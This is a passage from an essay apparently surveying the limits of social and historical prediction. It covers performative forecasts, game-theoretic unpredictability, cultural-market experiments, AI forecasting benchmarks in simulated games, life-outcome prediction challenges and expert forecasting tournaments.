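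Roth and Ryckman seem right about chaos in the strict sense. Without equations, world history has no Lyapunov time, so we can't calculate a prediction horizon for it as we can for weather. But history can be sensitive to small causes whether or not it is chaotic. Ordinary evidence supports each step from a delayed evening to the conception of a different child, or from a ballot layout to a different president.

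### What amplifies small causes and what absorbs them

Most accidents have no visible effect on public life, partly because they cancel out. Suppose that each of six million voters chose between two candidates by tossing a coin. The standard deviation of the winning margin would be the square root of six million, or about 2,450 votes, which is more than the margin that decided Florida in 2000. But a lead of one percentage point would be 60,000 votes, and independent accidents would almost never overturn it. A confusing ballot, a storm or a scandal is more likely to change the result because it pushes many voters in the same direction.

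Incentives can also steady an average while individual behaviour remains chaotic. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied a huge population choosing repeatedly between two options that get worse as more people use them, such as two roads. Let x be the share who take the first road, b the share at which both roads are equally slow, and a the speed at which people adapt. In the simplest case, where everyone adapts alike, the quantity u = ln(x/(1 − x)) changes each day by

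next u = u − a(x − b)

When the first road is too crowded, x is above b, and people move away from it. If they adapt too fast, they overshoot, and traffic can become chaotic. Adding up the changes over T days, however, gives

average of x − b = (first u − last u)/(aT)

Since u stays within bounds, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. The average share on the first road therefore approaches b, even if nobody can predict next month's traffic. Bielawski and colleagues prove this for populations in which people adapt at different speeds. Average delays are still longer than they would be if traffic settled down.

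Institutions can limit how much accidents change later events. From 1952, anyone could have predicted that Charles would be the next British monarch if he outlived his mother and the monarchy survived, and he became king 70 years later. Hereditary succession avoided the long series of contests that a person must win to become an American president. It still depended on chance at conception, so nobody could have described Charles before his parents conceived him.

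The number of wars that will start in a decade is easier to predict than when each will start. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) examined 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The gaps between successive outbreaks ranged from 0 to 18 years and averaged 1.91 years. This pattern was largely consistent with a constant chance of a new war each year. At that rate, about three-quarters of decades would have three to seven new wars. The number of deaths varies much more, because a few enormous wars can account for most of them.

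Small causes matter most to who is born, who wins a close contest, when a particular war starts and how a price moves on a given day. Most have little effect on birth totals, vote shares or average traffic. But a small change in a total can matter if it crosses a threshold, as when a thousand votes barely change a candidate's share but decide who governs. Whether a different winner would have governed differently is a separate question, and the sudden deaths of leaders provide better evidence on it.

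Small causes can also have lasting effects without chaos. Sanders and colleagues found that when players' interests mostly agree and their memories are long, they usually settle into one of several stable patterns, depending on where they started. A small early difference can decide which pattern they reach, and the pattern is then hard to disturb. If institutions form this way, they could be hard to predict before they form but easy to predict afterwards.

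## Limits that arise because the predictor is part of society

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts, because people learn of it and respond. Such a self-affecting forecast can make itself false or true. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a film and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it.

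*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy, and that this made correct forecasts impossible. This difficulty does not come from chaos, and measuring the economy more precisely would not remove it.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

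Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will win a share p of the vote, and the candidate then wins a share R(p). The forecast comes true if

p = R(p)

Take a bandwagon effect, in which some voters move towards whoever is ahead. Suppose the candidate wins 52% if the pollster forecasts a tie, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the vote:

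R(p) = 0.52 + 0.3(p − 0.5)

If the pollster publishes 52%, the candidate wins 52.6%, so the forecast is 0.6 points too low. The forecast is accurate when the published share p equals the resulting share R(p), which gives 0.7p = 0.37, or p ≈ 52.9%.

Such a solution always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the vote. When the forecast is 0%, the actual share cannot be below it, and when the forecast is 100%, the actual share cannot be above it. The two must therefore be equal for at least one forecast from 0% to 100%.

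Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objected that voters' reaction may well jump at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose 4% of all voters support a candidate as a protest but don't want the candidate to win, so they desert if a forecast puts the candidate above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a vote of 48%, and any other forecast leads to 52%, so no forecast the pollster could publish would be correct.

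In a race between two candidates, a bandwagon effect can't remove the solution in the same way, though Scriven thought it could. A bandwagon makes a candidate's vote share jump upwards when the forecast changes from defeat to victory, and only a downward jump can prevent the actual share from matching any forecast. If the candidate wins 48% after a forecast of defeat and 52% after a forecast of victory, forecasts of 48% and 52% are both correct, and the pollster decides the election by choosing which one to publish.

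It therefore matters which effect is more common. A survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect and no underdog effect (sympathy votes for a party that is behind). But *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, reports that published findings on the strength of both effects conflict. Correct public forecasts may be harder to make for economies than for elections. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

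### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues extended these ideas to machine learning, under the name "performative prediction". For example, a bank's model of who will repay a loan changes how applicants behave, and the bank later retrains the model on the resulting data. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model.

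When people react weakly, retraining alone leads to a stable model. In the bandwagon example, if the pollster could repeat the election and publish each result as the next forecast, the forecast's distance from the correct one would shrink to 30% of its size each time. If voters instead reacted against the forecast, so that each extra point in it lowered the result by 1.5 points, the distance would grow by half each time, even though a correct forecast would still exist.

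A pollster who knew R could solve the equation directly, but this becomes much harder when a model has many interacting parts. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the feedback is slightly too strong for retraining to work reliably, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for this. Unlimited computing power would overcome that obstacle, but the paper also proves that any method based on repeated retraining can need exponentially many rounds. If each round means publishing forecasts and waiting for people to react, a faster computer does not help much.

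Randomness offers a way around the problem. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, showed that a forecaster can train a series of models with a standard learning method and then pick one at random. On average, no single alternative model would have fitted the resulting data much better. This works however people react, even if a small change in the model abruptly changes their reactions.

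Stable forecasts can still be uninformative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event is always one percentage point more likely than a forecast of 50% or less, and one point less likely than any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a tiny amount more is right on average, but has a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing. Announcing 0% would reduce the event's probability to 1% and improve the score to 0.01.

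An influential forecaster can score well by finding out how people behave or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. An influential forecaster's accurate record is therefore weak evidence of foresight unless we know how much the forecasts changed the results.

A conditional forecast can also be correct when every unconditional forecast would be wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur, so any forecast of what will happen is wrong. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many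 cases without distancing and few with it. This works if the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision about distancing, but it leaves open whether distancing will be ordered.

### Predicting someone who predicts you

A forecaster can avoid these problems by keeping the forecast secret, but acting on it may reveal it. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully.

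Morgenstern illustrated the harder case with a scene from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing from London to Dover by train, pursued by his enemy Professor Moriarty, and the train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Holmes wants to get off where Moriarty does not. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and go to Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. This reasoning can continue without end, and greater intelligence on both sides only adds steps to it.

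Scriven turned this kind of regress into a general argument. It concerns a person who wants above all to do something different from what a predictor expects. The person knows everything the predictor knows, and has the time and computing power to work out what it implies. If that information implied that the person would choose Dover, they would discover this and choose Canterbury. So the predictor cannot use the information to make a correct prediction, even a secret one, because the person can work it out without being told. This differs from the case of Ismael's box with coloured lights, which had to be given the prediction.

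In their 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in this argument. Scriven assumed that the predictor and the avoider could both finish their calculations, but Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe it. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more calculation one does, the more the other needs. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds, and if only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess. Either could be beaten by a sufficiently powerful opponent. Letting the avoider calculate for as long as necessary does not save Scriven's argument, because if the predictor does the same, they might never stop.

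The reply seems right, and it means Scriven's argument gives people little protection from a far more intelligent predictor. They can't repeat its calculations, so it could often predict them as long as it hid what it knew. They could still protect themselves by tossing a coin. If Holmes picks his station by a coin toss that Moriarty can't foresee, Moriarty has a one in two chance of catching him, however clever he is. The irreducible part of the Brier score is then 0.25, the highest it can be.

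A random choice is harder to predict when there are more options. In Scriven's Cold War example, the United States has enough anti-missile defences to give one city a 75% chance of surviving an attack. If the Soviet Union chooses at random between two cities, the defence has a 37.5% chance of success. With five possible targets, this falls to 15%. The United States could still predict that the attack would be on one of those five cities, but not which one.

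Several equally capable predictors with opposed aims would be in the position of Holmes and Moriarty. None could count on finishing its calculation of what the others would do, and each would have a reason to randomise. Their decisions against one another could therefore be among the hardest events to predict, even if all of them could predict ordinary people well. Predictors with shared aims would avoid this problem because they could announce their plans and keep to them.

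Predictors can also disturb one another unintentionally. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) studied groups of learning systems that retrain on data they have all influenced. Suppose a one-point change in one trading firm's forecasts moves a second firm's by up to 1.5 points, and a one-point change in the second firm's moves the first's by up to 0.5. A disturbance that starts at the first firm then returns to it at no more than 0.75 times its original size, and it dies out. If the second firm's effect on the first were up to 0.8 instead, the disturbance could return at 1.2 times its original size. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that such groups always settle down when feedback around the whole network is below a threshold of this kind. Above the threshold, there is no general guarantee. They constructed cases in which each member sees only its own part of the system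 and losses keep mounting for a time, whatever learning method the members use.

### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can work out today what they will only discover tomorrow, because working it out would mean discovering it today.

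A serious weakness of this argument is that people can predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. The trend continued for decades, although Moore could not have described most of the inventions that sustained it. Other forecasts depend on the spread of existing knowledge. Someone who predicted in 1997 that North Korea would one day test a nuclear weapon did not need to foresee any new physics.

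Popper's argument still applies when the effects of a discovery depend on its content. A forecaster in 1900 could have predicted that physics would advance, but not that it would lead to a weapon that changed how great powers dealt with one another.

Popper's argument also limits only how well a predictor can foresee its own discoveries. A predictor that already knew much more than anyone else could foresee what others would find. If it also had unlimited computing power, it would already have drawn every conclusion that its evidence allowed, including every mathematical proof it could ever use. It could then learn only from new observations, so Popper's limit would be the ordinary limit set by missing information.

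### Patterns that break when policy relies on them

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past data may disappear once a government bases policy on it. Perdomo calls this argument, known as the Lucas critique, a turning point in macroeconomics.

The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the United States in the 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could buy lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But suppose that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

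unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation and get 6%, unemployment falls from 5% to 3%. Once they expect 6%, workers demand higher wages and firms set higher prices in advance, so unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. In the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

If expected inflation had stayed at 2% throughout, a thousand years of data from before the policy would have made the old pattern look more certain without showing what would happen when expectations changed. Lucas proposed modelling the aims and expectations behind people's behaviour, which might stay the same or change predictably under a new policy. A perfect reasoner would do this better than economists can, but several models may fit the old data equally well and predict different results under the new policy.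 A trial on part of the population could rule out some of them, although it might not show what would happen once everyone expected the policy to continue.

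## Experiments that repeat a social process, and contests to predict individual lives

History happens only once, so nobody can count how often an election or a war would have gone the other way. But researchers can run a small social process many times from the same starting conditions, and the differences between the runs show how much those conditions left undetermined. Where a process can't be rerun, researchers have tried to study this indirectly by gathering very rich data and seeing where predictions stop improving.

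### Hit songs in parallel worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called MusicLab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned this second group to eight separate worlds, each starting with no downloads, and showed people only the counts from their own world.

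To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds. A song with 5% of the downloads in one world and 1% in another has a gap of four percentage points. Some gap is inevitable because people's tastes differ, and gaps appeared even between groups who chose independently. Seeing other people's choices made the gaps larger and the market more unequal, with the most popular songs taking a larger share. Both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of popularity.

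The independent listeners' choices measure each song's appeal. The most appealing songs seldom flopped and the least appealing seldom became hits, but results for the rest varied widely. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th among the independent listeners, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another.

A simple urn shows how copying can have this effect. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles down in every run, but it can settle anywhere from 0% to 100%. Before the first draw all of these results are equally likely, so intelligence does not help a forecaster at that point. A forecaster who waits for some early draws learns a great deal. If seven of the first ten are red, the best forecast of the final share is 67%, with a standard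 deviation of 13 percentage points. If 700 of the first 1,000 are red, the best forecast is 70%, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

The eight worlds also differed in who happened to arrive first. Someone who knew every visitor's taste and the order of their visits might have predicted the hits much better. The experiment therefore shows that a song's appeal to the public does not determine its success, but it leaves open whether that success could have been predicted from all obtainable information.

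In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later tested whether false information about a song's popularity could become true. They reversed the popularity ranking in a market with 12,207 participants, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Whoever controlled the early rankings could therefore choose many of the winners without being able to predict what would have happened otherwise.

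### Which party takes which side

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the same design to politics. Its two experiments had 4,581 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. They answered questions about issues on which neither party had a settled position, such as whether to use artificial intelligence to spot criminals online. In some worlds, participants answered without knowing what others thought, while in the rest they could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree.

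This information made the parties disagree more, but the side each party took varied from world to world. Democrats favoured using AI against online criminals more than Republicans did in one world, and less in another. A forecaster could have predicted that the parties would divide over such an issue, but not which party would support it. As in the urn, the first few answers had a lasting effect, because later participants tended to follow their own party.

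These results apply best to new issues. A party's position on a proposed tax cut would be fairly easy to predict from its existing supporters, donors and commitments. Real parties also have leaders, whose early statements are not a random sample of their supporters' opinions. The experiment makes it plausible that some current party divisions began by accident, but it doesn't show which ones.

A handful of worlds also gives only a rough estimate of a probability. If something happens in four worlds out of eight, the estimate is 50% with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. A thousand worlds would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points. Nobody can recruit enough people for that, but a computer simulation can be rerun as often as necessary.

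### A strategy game replayed a thousand times

Lee and colleagues' simulations for ForecastBench-Sim included eight games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. In each game, five computer-controlled civilizations founded cities, developed technology, made treaties and fought. Lee and colleagues replayed each game a thousand times from turn 60 to turn 210. They gave 24 AI models a report on each game up to turn 60 and asked about later events, such as whether one civilization would capture a city from another by turn 90.

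For 750 questions whose true probability q, measured from the replays, was between about 5% and 95%, the penalty for a forecast f was (f − q)². This penalty hardly distinguishes between forecasts of rare events, since confusing a chance of 0.1% with one of 4% costs only 0.0015. For rare events, Lee and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic penalty, measured in bits:

q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

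If q is 1%, a forecast of 5% loses about 0.04 bits and a forecast of 20% loses 0.26. The models did badly by this measure because their forecasts for rare events averaged 21%, when the true average was 2%.

No model beat the base rate on the 750 middling questions. Lee and colleagues calculated the base rate for each question from how often the same kind of event happened in replays of the other seven games. The base rate's average penalty was 0.074, compared with 0.103 for the best model and 0.141 for the average model. The models did not have these records, so the comparison favours the base rate. But forecasting 50% on every question also beat every model, with a penalty of 0.075. The choice of questions helped this forecast, because their true probabilities were spread evenly around one half.

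The models' average penalty can be broken down to show what went wrong:

average of (f − q)² = (mean f − mean q)² + variance of f + variance of q − 2 × covariance of f and q

0.141 = 0.041 + 0.050 + 0.075 − 0.025

The models' forecasts averaged 31% when the true probabilities averaged 50%, which added 0.041 to their error. Variation in their forecasts from question to question added another 0.050, but the forecasts followed the true probabilities so loosely that this reduced the error by only 0.025. Someone who always says 50% has an error of only 0.075, which comes from the variation in the true probabilities.

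Some of this error may have been unavoidable, because the report given to the models left out much of the saved game, including the map. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how well AI can forecast real events. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that AI has probably matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on real events.

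### How the spread of outcomes grew

The replays also show how much uncertainty would remain for a forecaster who knew everything in the saved game except the random numbers to come. For quantities, such as how many cities a civilization would have, Lee and colleagues asked for five percentiles of the possible outcomes. They scored these on a scale where 1 is roughly the full range of likely outcomes for a typical question of that kind. A perfect forecaster's average error would have more than tripled, from about 0.06 at turn 90 (30 turns ahead) to 0.21 at turn 210 (150 turns ahead).

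A simple baseline, which added the typical change seen in other games to the current value, came fairly close to this limit. Its error was 0.12 at turn 90, of which about half was irreducible, and 0.31 at turn 210, of which about 70% was irreducible. The AI models were much further from the limit. Their error above that of a perfect forecaster rose from 0.35 to 0.82.

On the middling yes-or-no questions, by contrast, the models' average penalty hardly changed with the horizon, partly because Lee and colleagues chose questions with the same mix of true probabilities at every horizon. In an earlier version of the study, from June 2026, they did not select questions this way and continued each game only once. The average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.287 at turn 210, then fell slightly to 0.264 at turn 270. With only one continuation per game, there was no way to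 tell how much of the increase was irreducible.

In the November version, the base rate became more accurate at longer horizons, with its penalty falling from 0.096 to 0.057. This is probably because the position at turn 60 mattered less as time passed, so the games became more alike. Base rates become the best long-range weather forecasts for a similar reason.

Comparisons between civilizations also remained easier to predict than particular events. The models' penalty on questions about whether a given civilization would lead in technology fell from 0.133 at turn 90 to 0.017 at turn 210. Their penalty on questions about whether a civilization would lose a given number of cities rose from 0.128 to 0.378. Each of these results is based on only a few dozen questions.

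Lee and colleagues also told the models one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a war had begun or a civilization had lost three cities, and asked for new forecasts. On average, these facts changed the true probability of a later event by only 7 percentage points, even though the researchers favoured dramatic ones. The models changed their forecasts by 17 points. These changes were usually in the right direction when the fact mattered, but they were the wrong size, and the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

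### Other simulated worlds

In Lee and colleagues' other simulations, much more of the future was already settled. They paused 15 cities in Micropolis, a version of the game SimCity, and asked the same 25 questions about each city at horizons of three to ten game years. Only a third of these questions had a true probability between 5% and 95%. More than a quarter were about events that never happened in a thousand replays. These shares depend on which questions the researchers chose, so they do not measure how predictable the simulated cities are in general.

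In the disease simulation, outcomes could vary less over a longer horizon. In the slowest of four epidemics, a typical replay had 1,669 new infections in the next 20 days, and a perfect forecaster's average error would have been 52 people. Over 40 days there were 2,824 infections, but the error fell to 45 because the disease was running out of people to infect. Vaccinating a quarter of the population slowed the epidemic and made the error grow with the horizon, from 37 people over 20 days to 52 over 40 days.

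In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a different method to estimate the limit of prediction in Freeciv. They replayed 92 saved positions eight times each with new random numbers, and compared the results with a forecast that extended current trends. Knowing the complete state of the game would have removed about 68% of this forecast's error in predicting quantities, leaving 32% that was irreducible. The best AI model removed 37%, a little over half of what was possible. The irreducible share is smaller than in Lee and colleagues' study, probably in part because extending a trend is a weaker baseline than learning from other games.

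Li and colleagues also tested whether an observer could infer facts that the report did not state. Each civilization had hidden traits, such as aggression, that affected its behaviour. A statistical method that used 33 measures of behaviour over 80 turns could tell which of two civilizations had more of a trait only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A better method might be right more often, but a trait that has so little visible effect on behaviour is hard for anyone to infer. A human leader's private intentions could be similarly hard to infer.

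Greater ability may not always bring a forecaster closer to the limit. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models gave better forecasts of Freeciv quantities 30 turns ahead but worse ones 210 turns ahead. These models recognised rapid growth better but extended it too far. One model's reasoning included the possibility that Brazil's inflation in the 1980s might stop, but its central forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. Lee and colleagues' November study did not find this reversal in Freeciv, although it looked only 150 turns ahead.

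All these limits come from random numbers that programmers put into the games. The computer players follow fixed rules and never read a forecast or invent a new kind of institution. Replays can therefore measure exactly how much of a simulated world is irreducibly unpredictable, but they can't show how much of the real world is.

### Predicting individual lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a study of 4,242 American families. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables collected between each child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced. They could train their models on the outcomes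 of half the families, and the organisers tested the predictions on others.

The measure of success was

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the predictions)/(average squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average. The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only a little better than those of a simple model that used four variables chosen by a researcher.

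Predictors can be informative even when R² is low. Suppose half of all families have a 2% chance of eviction and half have a 10% chance, and a forecaster knows which are which. The average chance is 6%, so guessing 6% for every family has an expected squared error of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Knowing each family's true risk reduces this by 0.04² = 0.0016, which is an R² of about 0.03. The forecaster knows which families face five times the risk of the others, but still can't say which will be evicted.

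For grades, the highest R² possible with the survey data depends on how much grades differ among children with identical records. If the standard deviation were 0.7 grade points among all children and 0.6 among children with the same record, the limit would be 1 − 0.36/0.49, or about 0.27. But with 13,000 variables, no two children have the same record, so nobody can calculate the limit directly. The contest shows only that it is at least as high as the best team's result.

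Many teams reached about the same accuracy, made similar predictions and had large errors on the same families, which may point to a limit on how well these outcomes can be predicted. However, all the teams learned from the same two thousand or so families, too few to reveal a complicated pattern among thousands of variables. A perfect reasoner who already understood how children develop might have made better use of the same data.

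To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They distinguished learning error, which comes from having too few examples, from error that would remain with unlimited examples of the same data. The second kind arose because some important events happened after data collection for the contest stopped at age nine, and because the survey omitted or poorly measured other things that mattered.

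Better surveys could reduce the error from missing questions, but an accident at age 12 might be unpredictable from anything known at age nine. The interviews show that both problems exist, but not how much of the error each one caused. They also took place after the outcomes were known, when it is easy to explain whatever happened. To show that a missing fact would have improved the predictions, researchers would have to collect it in advance and test it on new families.

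Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) later used a much larger data set, Danish government records on about six million people, in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a new job or a diagnosis, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and was right about 78% of the time on a test group in which half had died.

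That accuracy would be much less impressive in the general population, where few people of that age die within four years. Suppose 2% do, and the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. Of the people it predicted would die, only about 7% would. The model did better than earlier methods, so some of their error was avoidable. The records contain little about diet, friendships or plans, and the result does not show how much of the remaining error such information would remove.

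The Dutch PreFer challenge asked teams to use information up to 2020 to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024). It was designed to compare two kinds of data. Teams could use a detailed survey that covered people's attitudes and whether they planned to have children, or government records that cover the whole population but don't include this information. If the survey allows better predictions despite its much smaller size, then information missing from the government records explains part of the error in predictions based on them. If neither source allows good predictions, the cause could still be something that both leave out.

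### How far a post will spread

Online sharing offers unusually complete data on a social process. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many times users would share a Twitter post, using only information available before it spread. They had data on a huge number of posts, including each post's content, its author and the author's past success. Their best model explained less than half of the variation in how widely posts spread, and a model using only the author's past success did nearly as well.

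Adding more information improved the predictions only slightly, which suggests that the model was near a limit, but it might only have lacked the right kind of information. To investigate this, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter, where they knew everything except the chance events to come. Predictions could be much more accurate than on the real Twitter if every post was equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing. When posts differed slightly in appeal, or the forecaster's estimates of appeal were slightly wrong, the best possible accuracy fell to roughly that of the real predictions.

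A simplified calculation shows why small errors matter so much. Suppose each person who shares a post leads r others to share it, on average. The expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If each person who shares a post leads an average of r others to share it, and r is below 1, the average total number of sharers is 1/(1 − r). This is 10 when r is 0.9 and 20 when r is 0.95, so a slight misjudgement of a post's appeal can halve or double the forecast. Even a forecaster who knows r exactly will often be far off, because most posts stop spreading almost at once and a few spread very widely. If r is 0.9 and the number of people each sharer influences follows a Poisson distribution, the total has a standard deviation of 30, three times its average.

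Martin and colleagues concluded that their real predictions were probably close to the best anyone could realistically achieve. Their simulation supports this only if real sharing is as random as they assumed. A forecaster who knew which people would be online and what interested each of them could predict some of the decisions that the simulation left to chance.

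## What forecasting tournaments show about accuracy over time

In a forecasting tournament, researchers ask many people for the probabilities of many events and score the answers once the results are known. The scores can show whether anybody still beats a simple baseline at a given horizon. If somebody does so reliably, events of that kind are predictable at least that far ahead, and a better reasoner might predict them even earlier. Tournaments can't measure irreducible uncertainty, because nobody can rerun a real election or war.

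### Experts against base rates

From 1987 to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists in politics and economics for a study he published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, each expert made forecasts about four countries, two within their field and two outside it, on about 17 subjects. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether economic growth over the next two or five years would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

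Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing, experts from other fields and simple statistical rules. Specialists struggled to beat outsiders, or base rates for changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that rules extending current trends beat all the experts, as did formal statistical models. Journalists often summarised the study as showing that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock and colleagues say it did not show this.

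Another common claim is that expert accuracy fell to chance within five years, so forecasting any further ahead is futile. Tetlock himself wrote in a 2015 book that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". How far it declined is clearer if we split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error + b(1 − b) − discrimination

Here b is the base rate, the share of events that happened, so a forecaster who always states b scores b(1 − b). Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often events given those probabilities happened. If events that a forecaster called 80% likely happen only 60% of the time, the gap is 0.2. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster beats the base rate when discrimination is larger than calibration error.

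The first two columns below come from the Open Philanthropy review, and the last is the difference between them.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Gain over base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in their field, 1–2 years ahead | 0.023 | 0.027 | +0.004 |
| Experts in their field, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 0.026 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
| Experts outside their field, 1–2 years ahead | 0.024 | 0.023 | −0.001 |
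| Experts outside their field, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 0.020 | 0.021 | +0.001 |

Specialists thus went from slightly better than the base rate to slightly worse at the longer horizon. But their forecasts kept more than three-quarters of their discrimination, and still accounted for about 13% of the variation in outcomes, down from 16%. They did worse than the base rate because of avoidable overconfidence in their stated probabilities. Someone who had learned to correct for this could have used the same judgments to beat the base rate, though perhaps by less than these figures suggest, since some of the measured discrimination may be luck.

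Tetlock and colleagues state that the study had no data bearing directly on whether people can forecast more than three or five years ahead. When Tetlock published it, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones.

### What better forecasters gained

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, ran a much larger contest from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams answered hundreds of questions, such as whether naval clashes would break out in the South China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which some project members wrote, reports that the project had no statistical models for most questions and relied on volunteers from around the world.

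Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams. About 70% of them kept that status the following year, which would be very unlikely if they had mostly been lucky. In the project's best-known result on horizons, which Kokotajlo quotes, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate over the four years than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Much of the regular forecasters' error at 100 days was therefore avoidable.

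Two other results suggest that reasoning was a bigger problem than missing information. An hour of training in probability and the use of base rates improved accuracy in all four years. The project also beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who could see classified information, by 25% to 30%. At horizons of less than a year, access to classified information did not make up for the volunteers' advantages. This doesn't show that classified information is useless, because the two groups differed in other ways too, including how they combined individual forecasts.

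About 375 days before a question closed, the project's regular forecasters did roughly no better than chance at telling which events would happen. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. The Open Philanthropy review notes that this is consistent with a fairly slow decline over longer horizons. But most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. The few questions that stayed open for a year may have been easier than the rest, in which case the superforecasters' steady accuracy would be weak evidence of how accuracy declines.

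### Why distant events can look easier to predict

The same problem affects the large public forecasting websites. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, analysed about 45,000 forecasts from each of two such sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. Across all forecasts, the correlation between the horizon and the Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus, so accuracy hardly fell with distance. On PredictionBook it was −0.02, so forecasts about more distant events were very slightly more accurate.

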